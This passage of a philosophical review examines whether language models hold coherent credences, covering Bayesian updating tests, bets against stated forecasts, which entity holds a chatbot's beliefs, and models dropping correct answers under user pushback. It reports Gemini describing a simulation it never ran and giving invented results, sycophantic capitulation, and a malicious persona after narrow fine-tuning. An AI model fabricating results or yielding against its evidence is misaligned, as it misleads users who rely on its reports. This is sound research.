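Filbry and colleagues next used two games to test how models update their probabilities. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. They asked the model how well each candidate fitted all the answers so far, and compared its rating with the one implied by its separate judgements about each answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a platypus swims and 0.8 that it is smaller than a dog. If the two judgements are independent, the model should give a probability of 0.72 that a platypus fits both answers. The test checks whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other, regardless of how much it knows about animals.

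The second game, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins, so a model can't rely on memorised facts. The prompt gives the starting probability of each protein, the distribution of each experiment's results, and the results so far. In a small example with four equally likely proteins, one experiment's result was about 29 times as probable for "Xylocorein" as for "Nebulase" and practically ruled out the other two. Bayes' rule therefore gives Xylocorein 0.967 and Nebulase 0.033. Gemma gave them 0.643 and 0.357 when it answered immediately, and exactly the right figures when it reasoned first.

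This was typical. Without reasoning, the newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did little better than chance. By the end of both games, every model's average probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian player. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player throughout ProteinWorld and was mostly consistent for up to ten questions in 20 Questions. Most of the remaining errors in ProteinWorld came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of room to reason.

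In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the answer, and the usual method is to simulate many random cases. The table shows one example with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Protein | Correct probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
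| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini recognised in every case that it couldn't solve the problem exactly. When it had no way to run code, it described running a simulation and reported made-up results. When instructed not to simulate, it ignored some of the variation and gave a probability of zero to two outcomes that were still possible. This is a serious error because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right answer.

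### Calculating a credence and having one

Gemini's program calculated a probability of 0.372 for Chronocortin, and Gemini reported the number. It isn't obvious that Gemini itself had a credence of 0.372. A newsreader can announce a 37 per cent chance of rain without having any opinion about the weather, whereas a farmer who leaves her hay uncut because of the forecast has adopted it as her own credence.

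The same distinction applies to people who work out odds on paper. We normally count the result as their credence because they then rely on it. In ProteinWorld, a separate calculation used the model's stated probabilities to choose the next experiment. The good results show that the probabilities were accurate, but not that they guided anything the model itself did.

A researcher could then ask the model, "Is it Chronocortin?", and apply the Minimal Assent Connection. I would be surprised if the result were close to 0.372. A model that has just given Chronocortin a 37 per cent chance will probably answer "no" or "it's uncertain" nearly every time. Those answers may be sensible, in which case the mismatch is evidence against the Minimal Assent Connection at least as much as against the model.

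### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues tested pretrained models that answer without reasoning. In one of their examples, a speaker says "My favourite author is", and the model gives some probability to "Jane Austen" and some to "William Shakespeare". They measured how these probabilities changed when the speaker first said she preferred reading social observers. They also measured the probability the model gave to that preference after the speaker had named each author.

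Suppose a model starts with odds of 2 to 1 for Shakespeare over Austen, and the preference for social observers is four times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after "Shakespeare". The odds should then become 2 to 1 for Austen. If they become even, the model has moved in the right direction but only half as far as it should on a logarithmic scale.

For two options c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, the two quantities are

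expected update = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the changes in a model's confidence and the changes Bayes' theorem predicts, measured across 6,460 comparisons. It was positive for every model and generally rose with size. For Llama 3, it was 0.658 with about 1.2 billion parameters and 0.739 with 8 billion. Across all the models in five families, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Fluri and colleagues had found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because Fluri and colleagues' measure penalised confident predictions.

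A high coefficient doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. Every model updated too little on average. The slope of observed against expected updates would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, but it ranged from 0.295 to 0.482 among the models for which Imran and colleagues list figures. Even the best of these models moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. The largest model had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to today's largest models.

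*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the same coefficient to models playing games over many rounds. In one game, the opponent was one of two types, each with its own fixed probabilities of playing A or B. A probe on the model's activations estimated how confident the model was about the type. In the early rounds, changes in the probe's readings followed Bayes' rule more closely than changes in the model's stated answers did. By round 10, the coefficient for the probe's readings had fallen to less than half its initial value. For Llama 3.1 70B, the updates started at about the right size and later became too small. Some of the decline could be due to the probe, but the stated answers became less Bayesian too.

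### When exact updating gives worse answers

Bayesian updating doesn't always make a model more accurate. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' underlying probabilities are wrong.

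For example, a doctor might think the odds that a patient is ill are 1 to 10, and believe that a positive test is 50 times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, when it is really only 5 times as likely. If the test is positive and she applies Bayes' rule exactly, her credence that the patient is ill rises to 0.83, when it should be 0.33. If she habitually updates only half as far in log odds, it rises to 0.41, which is much closer. Under-updating could help models in the same way, although the best remedy would be to estimate the strength of the evidence more accurately.

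Rules of thumb can also make credences less accurate. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports that models' credences were often less accurate after the models received extra information. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because a rule of thumb can be better than exact updating on bad probabilities but worse than ignoring the evidence.

Bayes' rule is also useful for studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. A user's opinion may be some evidence, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to move towards it. *BASIL* (2025) tests whether a model moves too far by comparing the credence it states after seeing the user's opinion with the one Bayes' rule implies from its earlier probabilities. *BASIL* uses "beliefs" to mean only the probabilities a model gives when asked, and doesn't assume that they match anything inside the model.

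### Two ways to be Bayesian

A language model is almost automatically Bayesian about text. The probabilities it gives to whole passages are never negative, and they add to 1 over all passages of a given length. Each next-token probability is a conditional probability under this distribution, so when the model reads more text, its predictions change as conditioning requires.

Xie and colleagues proposed a more substantial sense in which models are Bayesian about text. They sought to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, after "Paris: France, Oslo: Norway, Lima:", a model will probably write "Peru". On their account, the model implicitly infers the task or concept that produced the examples, then uses it to predict what comes next.

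But good inferences about a text can differ from good inferences about the world. Suppose a prompt lists capital cities as "Australia: Sydney, Turkey: Istanbul, Nigeria: Lagos, Canada:". The examples are good evidence that the writer is confusing capitals with largest cities, so the probability that the next word is "Toronto" should go up. They are hardly any evidence that Toronto is the capital of Canada. A model that predicted "Toronto" might therefore understand the writer perfectly without mistaking the examples for evidence about Canada. The test with favourite authors concerns inferences about a text, because the model has to predict what a speaker will say. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a string of words may not be a good proxy for a credence.

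This explains how Zhu and Griffiths can find models' probability judgements incoherent and also propose that the errors come from implicit Bayesian inference. A model's predictions of the next word can fit Bayesian inference well even if the model outputs probabilities of 0.5 and 0.55 for an event and its opposite, which add up to more than 1.

### The martingale test

A coherent believer's current credence must equal the average of the credences she might have after learning something, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she expects her credence to rise on average, she should raise it now. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses this rule, the law of iterated expectation, to test credences that models report, but notes that someone can sincerely hold beliefs that violate it.

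*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) develops a related test for in-context learning. Its example is a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The model could predict patient 51's result directly, or it could first invent results for other patients and then predict the next one. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so averaged over many such runs, the prediction should match the direct one. Statisticians call a sequence of predictions with this property a martingale.

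For example, suppose one of two patients given a drug has recovered, and a model gives the third a 0.5 probability of recovering. If the model makes up a recovery for the third patient, its probability for the fourth rises to 0.6. If it makes up a failure, the probability falls to 0.4. Each happens half the time, so the average is still 0.5. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4, the average would be 0.55, so the model's own made-up outcomes would, on average, raise its estimate of how well the drug works.

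Falck and colleagues tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on artificial data such as coin flips. For coin flips, most models passed when they continued a sequence by half its length, although GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were much more common when the models continued it by twice its length. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

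The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than those on short ones, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues keep their sequences fairly short for this reason.

The test also assumes that the order of the patients doesn't matter. A Bayesian who expected later patients to do better could fail it without being incoherent. The failures therefore show that the models didn't treat the data as a sensible statistician would treat a trial in which patients come in no particular order. They don't show that the models broke the axioms of probability at the level of text, which is hardly possible.

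Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given in separate runs removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning could also reduce it. The settled probabilities were also better calibrated, with no loss of accuracy.

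Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They suspect that the earlier answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty. If so, the model becomes coherent by using those answers, much as Gemini did when given its earlier forecasts.

### Changing a belief by editing the weights

A model's answers can also change because someone edits its weights. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat such edits as a form of belief revision and ask what else should change as a result. The answer is often unclear. For example, if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could be both American, both Canadian, or both from another country.

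The right update also depends on background beliefs. Suppose every raven seen so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unobserved. Finding that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If trillions of objects remain unobserved, the apple is almost no evidence for that conclusion. Two rational believers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Tests allow for this if they use the model's own starting probabilities or, like ProteinWorld, state starting probabilities in the prompt. According to Hase and colleagues, earlier studies of model editing did not allow for it.

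Hase and colleagues therefore built a setting in which they could calculate the correct probabilities. They generated noisy sentences from the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. Suppose that, in such data, most people born in Paris speak French. If an edit changes someone's birthplace to Paris, the Bayesian model gives an exact new probability that the person speaks French, which researchers can compare with the language model's probability. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones because the edits did not properly update related facts.

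This resembles the artificial training text that Hofweber and colleagues proposed for separating failures of consistency from faithful copying of inconsistent data. But a failed edit isn't clearly a failure of rationality. If a surgeon altered someone's brain to make her believe she was born in Paris, and she still believed she had never been to France, we would blame the operation before her reasoning. Hase and colleagues themselves ask why a little fine-tuning should trigger whatever process of belief revision a model has learned. Evidence in a prompt is a fairer test because the model can respond to it using what it has learned.

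### Whether models have evidence

Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms of updating don't yet apply to language models, because models lack evidence. This is plausible for a model that has only been pretrained. If its prompt says that a zoologist has found a new egg-laying mammal, the model has to continue the text, which could equally be a news report or a novel. Its task makes the sentence evidence about what the writer will say next, but not about animals.

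The claim is much less convincing for a system that searches the web, reads documents and runs code. When a chatbot looks up a museum's opening hours and finds that the museum has closed for repairs, its answer depends on what has happened to the museum. People also get much of their evidence by reading. Someone who objects that the page is just more text to the model would need to explain why reading gives a person evidence. Part of a good answer is that a person can judge whether the source is reliable and treats what she reads differently from what she makes up.

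Current systems meet this standard only partly. Gemini had evidence when its program returned 0.372, but without code it treated imagined output as evidence too. The models that failed the martingale test also changed their predictions in response to things they had made up. These look like failures to distinguish evidence from guesswork, a criticism that makes sense only if the models have evidence.

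The evidence also usually lasts only as long as the text that contains it. The weights stay fixed, so in a new chat the model goes back to its old view of the museum unless the system has saved what the model found. But the model still has the evidence during the original chat, and we can criticise it for ignoring that evidence, just as we could criticise someone who forgot each day's news overnight for ignoring it during the day.

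## Whether ascribed beliefs predict what a model does, and whose beliefs they are

A model can report a well-calculated probability without using it for anything, as Gemini may have done in ProteinWorld. We can look for such cases by comparing a model's stated confidence with its choices.

People who test models for honesty need to know whether the beliefs ascribed to a model predict what it does, because an answer is a lie only if it conflicts with what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying, ascribes a belief to a model when its answers to related questions agree, and larger models passed this check more often. But a model could answer related questions consistently and still make choices that don't fit its answers.

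### One number behind sixteen answers

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested models' choices as well as their answers in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

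Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case:

| Type of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report of probability | 3 | Give the probability that this patient has kidney disease. |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen the patient if the probability is at least 20%. |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not. |
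| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as an unnecessary screening. |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. Someone whose credence is p expects to gain 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points from the bet, which is positive only if p is above 0.2.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a model's 16 answers about a case all depend on a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They used some of the cases to estimate how each answer depends on z. For each new case, they inferred z from the three reports and predicted the 13 decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports.

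### Why the link to action has to be simple

If z could affect the answers in any way, it would be easy to find a value of z that fits them. The number 0.1101001110101 could record 13 decisions, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", even if the model had made them by tossing a coin. We can rule this out by testing whether z predicts answers that weren't used to infer it, but passing that test doesn't guarantee that z is anything like a belief. A model might recommend screening for patients with low or high values of z but not for those in between. We could learn this pattern and predict the model's decisions, but we would have no reason to call z its confidence that the patient is ill.

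Smolin and Wilder therefore required a higher z to make "yes" more likely for every decision. In their main analysis, the link is

log odds of "yes" = a + b × log odds of z, where b is above 0

Each type of decision has its own a and b. With a = 1.4 and b = 2, the model answers "yes" half the time when z is about 0.33, which is in effect its threshold for acting. It answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 20 per cent when z is 0.2. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.5, the threshold is the same, but those figures become 59 and 42 per cent, so the decision depends only weakly on z. The analysis also assumes that z accounts for everything the answers about a case have in common, and that a model's stated probabilities average out to z.

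These restrictions barely reduced accuracy. When Smolin and Wilder allowed more flexible curves, or two hidden numbers instead of one, the predictions were nearly the same.

### Strong models and weak ones

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For example, if a model recommended screening for one patient and not for another, the prediction should be higher for the first. The predictions also explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers.

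The predictions remained accurate for unfamiliar problems. Smolin and Wilder could estimate the link from thresholds and costs and then predict bets, or estimate it from kidney disease and Werewolf and predict decisions about experiments. This is stronger evidence than success on familiar problems, because an ordinary statistical model trained only to predict screening decisions would be useless for Werewolf.

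For the best models, a single stated probability preserves over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This share counts only concordance above the chance level of 0.50. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93 per cent.

The less capable models did much worse. Their decisions generally moved in the right direction as z rose, but weakly and erratically, and the predictions lost more accuracy when the problem was unfamiliar. Their thresholds also depended on the wording. The models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, though Smolin and Wilder note that aversion to risk could justify this. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds were also the closest to those in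 its instructions.

The weaker models' scores leave out some of their failures, because the analysis includes only cases in which all 16 answers were in a usable format. Llama 3.1 70B's answers met this condition in 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra's in all of them.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Other experiments found large gaps between what models say and what they choose. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely future events were, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave the models betting odds and asked them to bet. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the odds imply 0.45, it should bet that the event will happen.

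The models bet on the side their own forecasts favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The models generally understood how to bet, since all except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time when the event was a fair coin toss at lopsided odds. The bets also weren't random, because when Pal and colleagues gave two different instructions about how to value winnings, each model mostly chose the same side under both. Something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, but it wasn't the forecast the model had reported.

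One possible explanation is that the models made a new forecast when they bet. The betting prompt included an instruction to make their own estimate first, along with the odds, which they hadn't seen before. The odds are some evidence about the event, so a sensible forecaster might move towards them. That alone wouldn't move an estimate past the odds. If the odds imply a probability of 0.45, an estimate that moves from 0.6 towards 0.45 is still above it. But if the first estimate was 0.47, a small random change could easily move it below 0.45.

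### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, reports a smaller gap. Four models judged whether patients had a condition in four tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying in children. In a separate context window, each model chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Yamin and colleagues don't assume they know the model's goals, so they can't call any single decision wrong. They test two conditions that should hold for almost any reasonable goals. First, the stated probability should reflect all the information the model has about the diagnosis. If a doctor regularly gives two patients the same 30 per cent chance of being ill but treats only the one who turns out to be ill, she has information that her stated probability leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, choices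 should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the failures were small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Knowing these models' decisions as well as their stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. In the second test, choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the requirement in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

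### Why the results differ

The three experiments measure different things. Suppose a model gives four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and we offer it a bet on each that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The model should accept whenever the probability is above a third, but it accepts only the first bet. By Pal and colleagues' standard, its second and third decisions contradict its forecasts. But the concordance is 1, because the model accepts the bet on the most likely event and rejects the others. Smolin and Wilder would say that the model has a degree of belief and an oddly high threshold for betting.

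If a model thinks about a patient twice, once to report a probability and once to make a decision, each answer reflects its opinion with a different random error. The decision can therefore reveal something the report missed, just as a second thermometer can improve on the first. The first test by Yamin and colleagues counts this as a failure of the report, because it checks whether the report itself could be the belief. Smolin and Wilder treat the report as one imperfect measurement of z. When they repeated a version of this test with z in place of the reported probability, the most capable models' average violation was below 5 per cent, although they calculated it differently.

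Differences between the models probably explain part of the disagreement too. Smolin and Wilder found that the gap between instructions and decisions was narrower in better models on the same tasks and measures. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and those that forecast more accurately usually bet more in line with their forecasts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were strong models for their time, still often bet against their own forecasts.

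The influence of the task is harder to judge. Kidney disease and heart disease are similar problems, so a change of subject can't easily explain the failures Yamin and colleagues found. Forecasting questions may be different, because the prompt contains little evidence and a model's estimate may vary more between attempts. No model appears in more than one of the three experiments, so giving GPT-5.6 Terra the Metaculus bets would help to separate the explanations.

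### What a sceptic can still say

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A good example for the sceptic is a spreadsheet that estimates a patient's risk of illness from her age and blood pressure, prints the figure, and recommends screening whenever the figure exceeds a threshold. That one number would predict all the spreadsheet's outputs, but hardly anyone thinks the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill.

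The models' success across domains is a partial answer, because a simple calculator can't also play Werewolf and judge experiments. This range matters a great deal to an interpretationist, who ascribes beliefs wherever they predict behaviour well. A representationalist would still want to know whether some state inside the model plays the role of z, the hidden number. z is a statistical estimate, and good predictions don't show that the network contains anything corresponding to it.

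The sceptic could also point out that every "decision" was a piece of text. The models recommended screening but didn't order it, and they didn't win or lose any points. Frankish could describe all 16 answers as moves in the chat game. The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model might write that the risk is about 30 per cent and then choose the option that fits that estimate. This doesn't count against the model, since a person might do the same on paper, but it leaves open whether the model's beliefs would guide a long task in which nobody asks it to estimate anything. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about unknowns with two possible answers, and they leave other kinds of task for future work.

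### The weights, the conversation or the character

If a chatbot believes that a patient is ill, something must hold that belief. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. Computers in different cities may also process successive parts of one conversation, while each computer handles many conversations at the same time.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him discuss what a chatbot seems to believe without deciding whether it really believes anything. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide. But we can first ask who has the beliefs, just as we can ask which of two witnesses gave a statement before asking whether it was sincere.

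According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chalmers rejects the model as the quasi-agent because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. He rejects the hardware because one conversation can move between machines. An instance follows the conversation wherever it runs, but some services switch models mid-conversation. Chalmers therefore favours the thread, a sequence of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

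Beckmann and Butlin think that when one model takes over from another, a new mind replaces the old one. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them to calculate later tokens. These results can include something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word of the line. If another model took over after Claude had written "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". A new computer running the *same* model would reconstruct almost exactly the same plan from the text.

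### Role play

The candidates so far don't include the character that the model is playing. Shanahan and two co-authors proposed in 2023 that we understand chatbots in terms of role play. On this view, the model can produce many characters, such as a physician or a conspiracy theorist, and continues the text as the character would. When an actor playing Romeo says that Juliet is dead, Romeo believes it but the actor doesn't. Similarly, a chatbot's statements would be evidence about the character, not the model.

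The comparison with an actor fails in one respect, because an actor has beliefs of his own and the model may have none. It also does not settle what "I" refers to when a chatbot uses it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Shanahan suggests in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that the referent may vary with the context.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 artificial documents from an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors disagreed with one another. Each document had a single author, and some of the authors had coherent beliefs. The network's output as a whole did not fit any coherent set of beliefs, but the network could still write coherent individual documents and imitate a particular author.

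Beckmann and Butlin argue that models have some stable sets of dispositions that recur across conversations and that we can interpret as characters with their own beliefs and values. They call these "personas". The helpful assistant is the clearest example. Another appears when a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to express malicious views about unrelated subjects. Researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to such traits, and they can change a model's character by adjusting its activations along those directions.

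Personas may affect what a model represents as true as well as its output. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction separating claims a model represents as true from those it represents as false depends on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found that ordinary role play, such as speaking as Charles Darwin, leaves these representations largely intact, while the malicious persona changes them more widely. If that is right, a model playing Darwin is like an actor who keeps his own beliefs while playing Romeo, but a change of persona comes closer to a change of belief.

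Beckmann and Butlin conclude that there are three serious candidates for what holds the beliefs: the instance, the part of an instance in which one persona is active, and the persona across all conversations, which they identify with the mechanisms in the model that produce it. The third candidate depends on personas having fairly sharp boundaries, and they admit that the evidence for this is still partial.

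### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder tested whether it matters in practice if we ascribe beliefs to a model's weights or to an instance. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then sampled five probabilities after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

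Suppose a model's answers about a patient range from 0.10 to 0.20 after one piece of reasoning and from 0.30 to 0.40 after another. Most of the variation then comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In the experiment, such differences typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case.

A second experiment collected all 16 answers after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning. But even answers that followed different reasoning predicted each other to some extent. Instances of one model therefore seem to start with similar opinions and diverge as they reason.

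The remaining half of the variation is a problem for the view that an instance has one settled credence. The model reasoned again before giving each probability, so even answers with the same opening followed different texts. Strictly, each new sentence creates a new instance, because it changes the text in the context window. We can treat the growing conversation as one believer who keeps thinking, but then we have to accept that the believer's opinion depends partly on chance.

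### When a disagreement is a contradiction

How we should judge inconsistent answers depends on what we count as the believer. If each instance is a separate believer, two instances that give different dates for a battle in separate chats merely disagree, as two people might. If one instance gives both dates in the same chat, it has contradicted itself or changed its belief.

| Answers | Believer is the weights | Believer is the instance | Believer is a persona within one instance | Believer is a persona across instances |
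|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chats with the same persona disagree | contradiction | disagreement | disagreement | contradiction |
| One persona gives both answers in one chat | contradiction | contradiction or change of mind | contradiction or change of mind | contradiction or change of mind |
| The persona changes during a chat, and so does the answer | contradiction | contradiction or change of mind | disagreement | disagreement |

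Beckmann and Butlin consider a version of the first row in which two users give the same persona conflicting but reliable-sounding reports about events after its training ended. If the persona is a single mind across conversations, it now believes both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin think this is less serious than a person holding both beliefs at once, because the mind has separate branches with different experiences. A person also has different experiences at different times, and we don't object when their beliefs differ as a result.

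Many consistency tests ask each question in a new chat. If the instance is the believer, the resulting assent set combines single answers from thousands of believers. Inconsistency in that set would be no more surprising than inconsistency in an opinion poll in which each person answered one question. Gemini's probabilities of 50 per cent for an event and 55 per cent for its opposite also came from separate chats, so on this view they belong to different believers.

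This defence is too generous, though, because people in a poll have different histories, whereas new chats with the same model all start from the same state. An instance with an empty context window is already disposed to output 50 per cent if asked one question and 55 per cent if asked the other. If belief consists of dispositions, the instance has incoherent credences even though it will only ever output one of them. The defence is much stronger when each chat has received different evidence or followed a different line of reasoning.

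### Giving way to the user

Chatbots often change a correct answer when a user objects to it. Pal and colleagues measured this on questions about code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. After each answer they replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer.

| Model | Kept correct answers | Kept incorrect answers | Link between confidence and keeping the answer |
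|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 60% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 61% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 27% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 52% | 0.56 |

The last column is a correlation, which is 1 if a model is always more likely to keep answers it is more confident in, and −1 if it is always less likely to. All the figures are averages over the four subjects, which obscures some strange results. For example, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B on general facts was −0.89, which means that it tended to give up its most confident answers most readily. In their study of belief stability, Dies and colleagues challenged models only by asking whether they were sure, whereas telling a model flatly that it is wrong gives it at least a little evidence.

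The models kept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, so the challenge seems to have partly prompted them to check their answers. But a model should also give up low-confidence answers more readily than high-confidence ones. Telling models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others generally made them better at this, which suggests that they had some information about their own confidence and weren't fully using it.

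When a model changes its answer during a conversation, the explanation depends on whether the belief belongs to the weights or to the instance in that conversation. The weights stay the same, so a new chat would probably produce the original answer again. If the instance is the believer, it may have changed its mind. The conversation may also have made the model more agreeable without changing what it represents as true, since there is evidence for a direction in models' activations that corresponds to sycophancy.

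A model's later choices could help distinguish a change of mind from simple agreement. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot gives in. A few messages later, she asks it to plan a visit to the national parliament. If it sends her to Sydney, the new belief is guiding its behaviour, at least in that conversation. If it sends her to Canberra, it was probably just agreeing with her. Pal and colleagues recorded only the model's next answer, so their results don't show which is more common.
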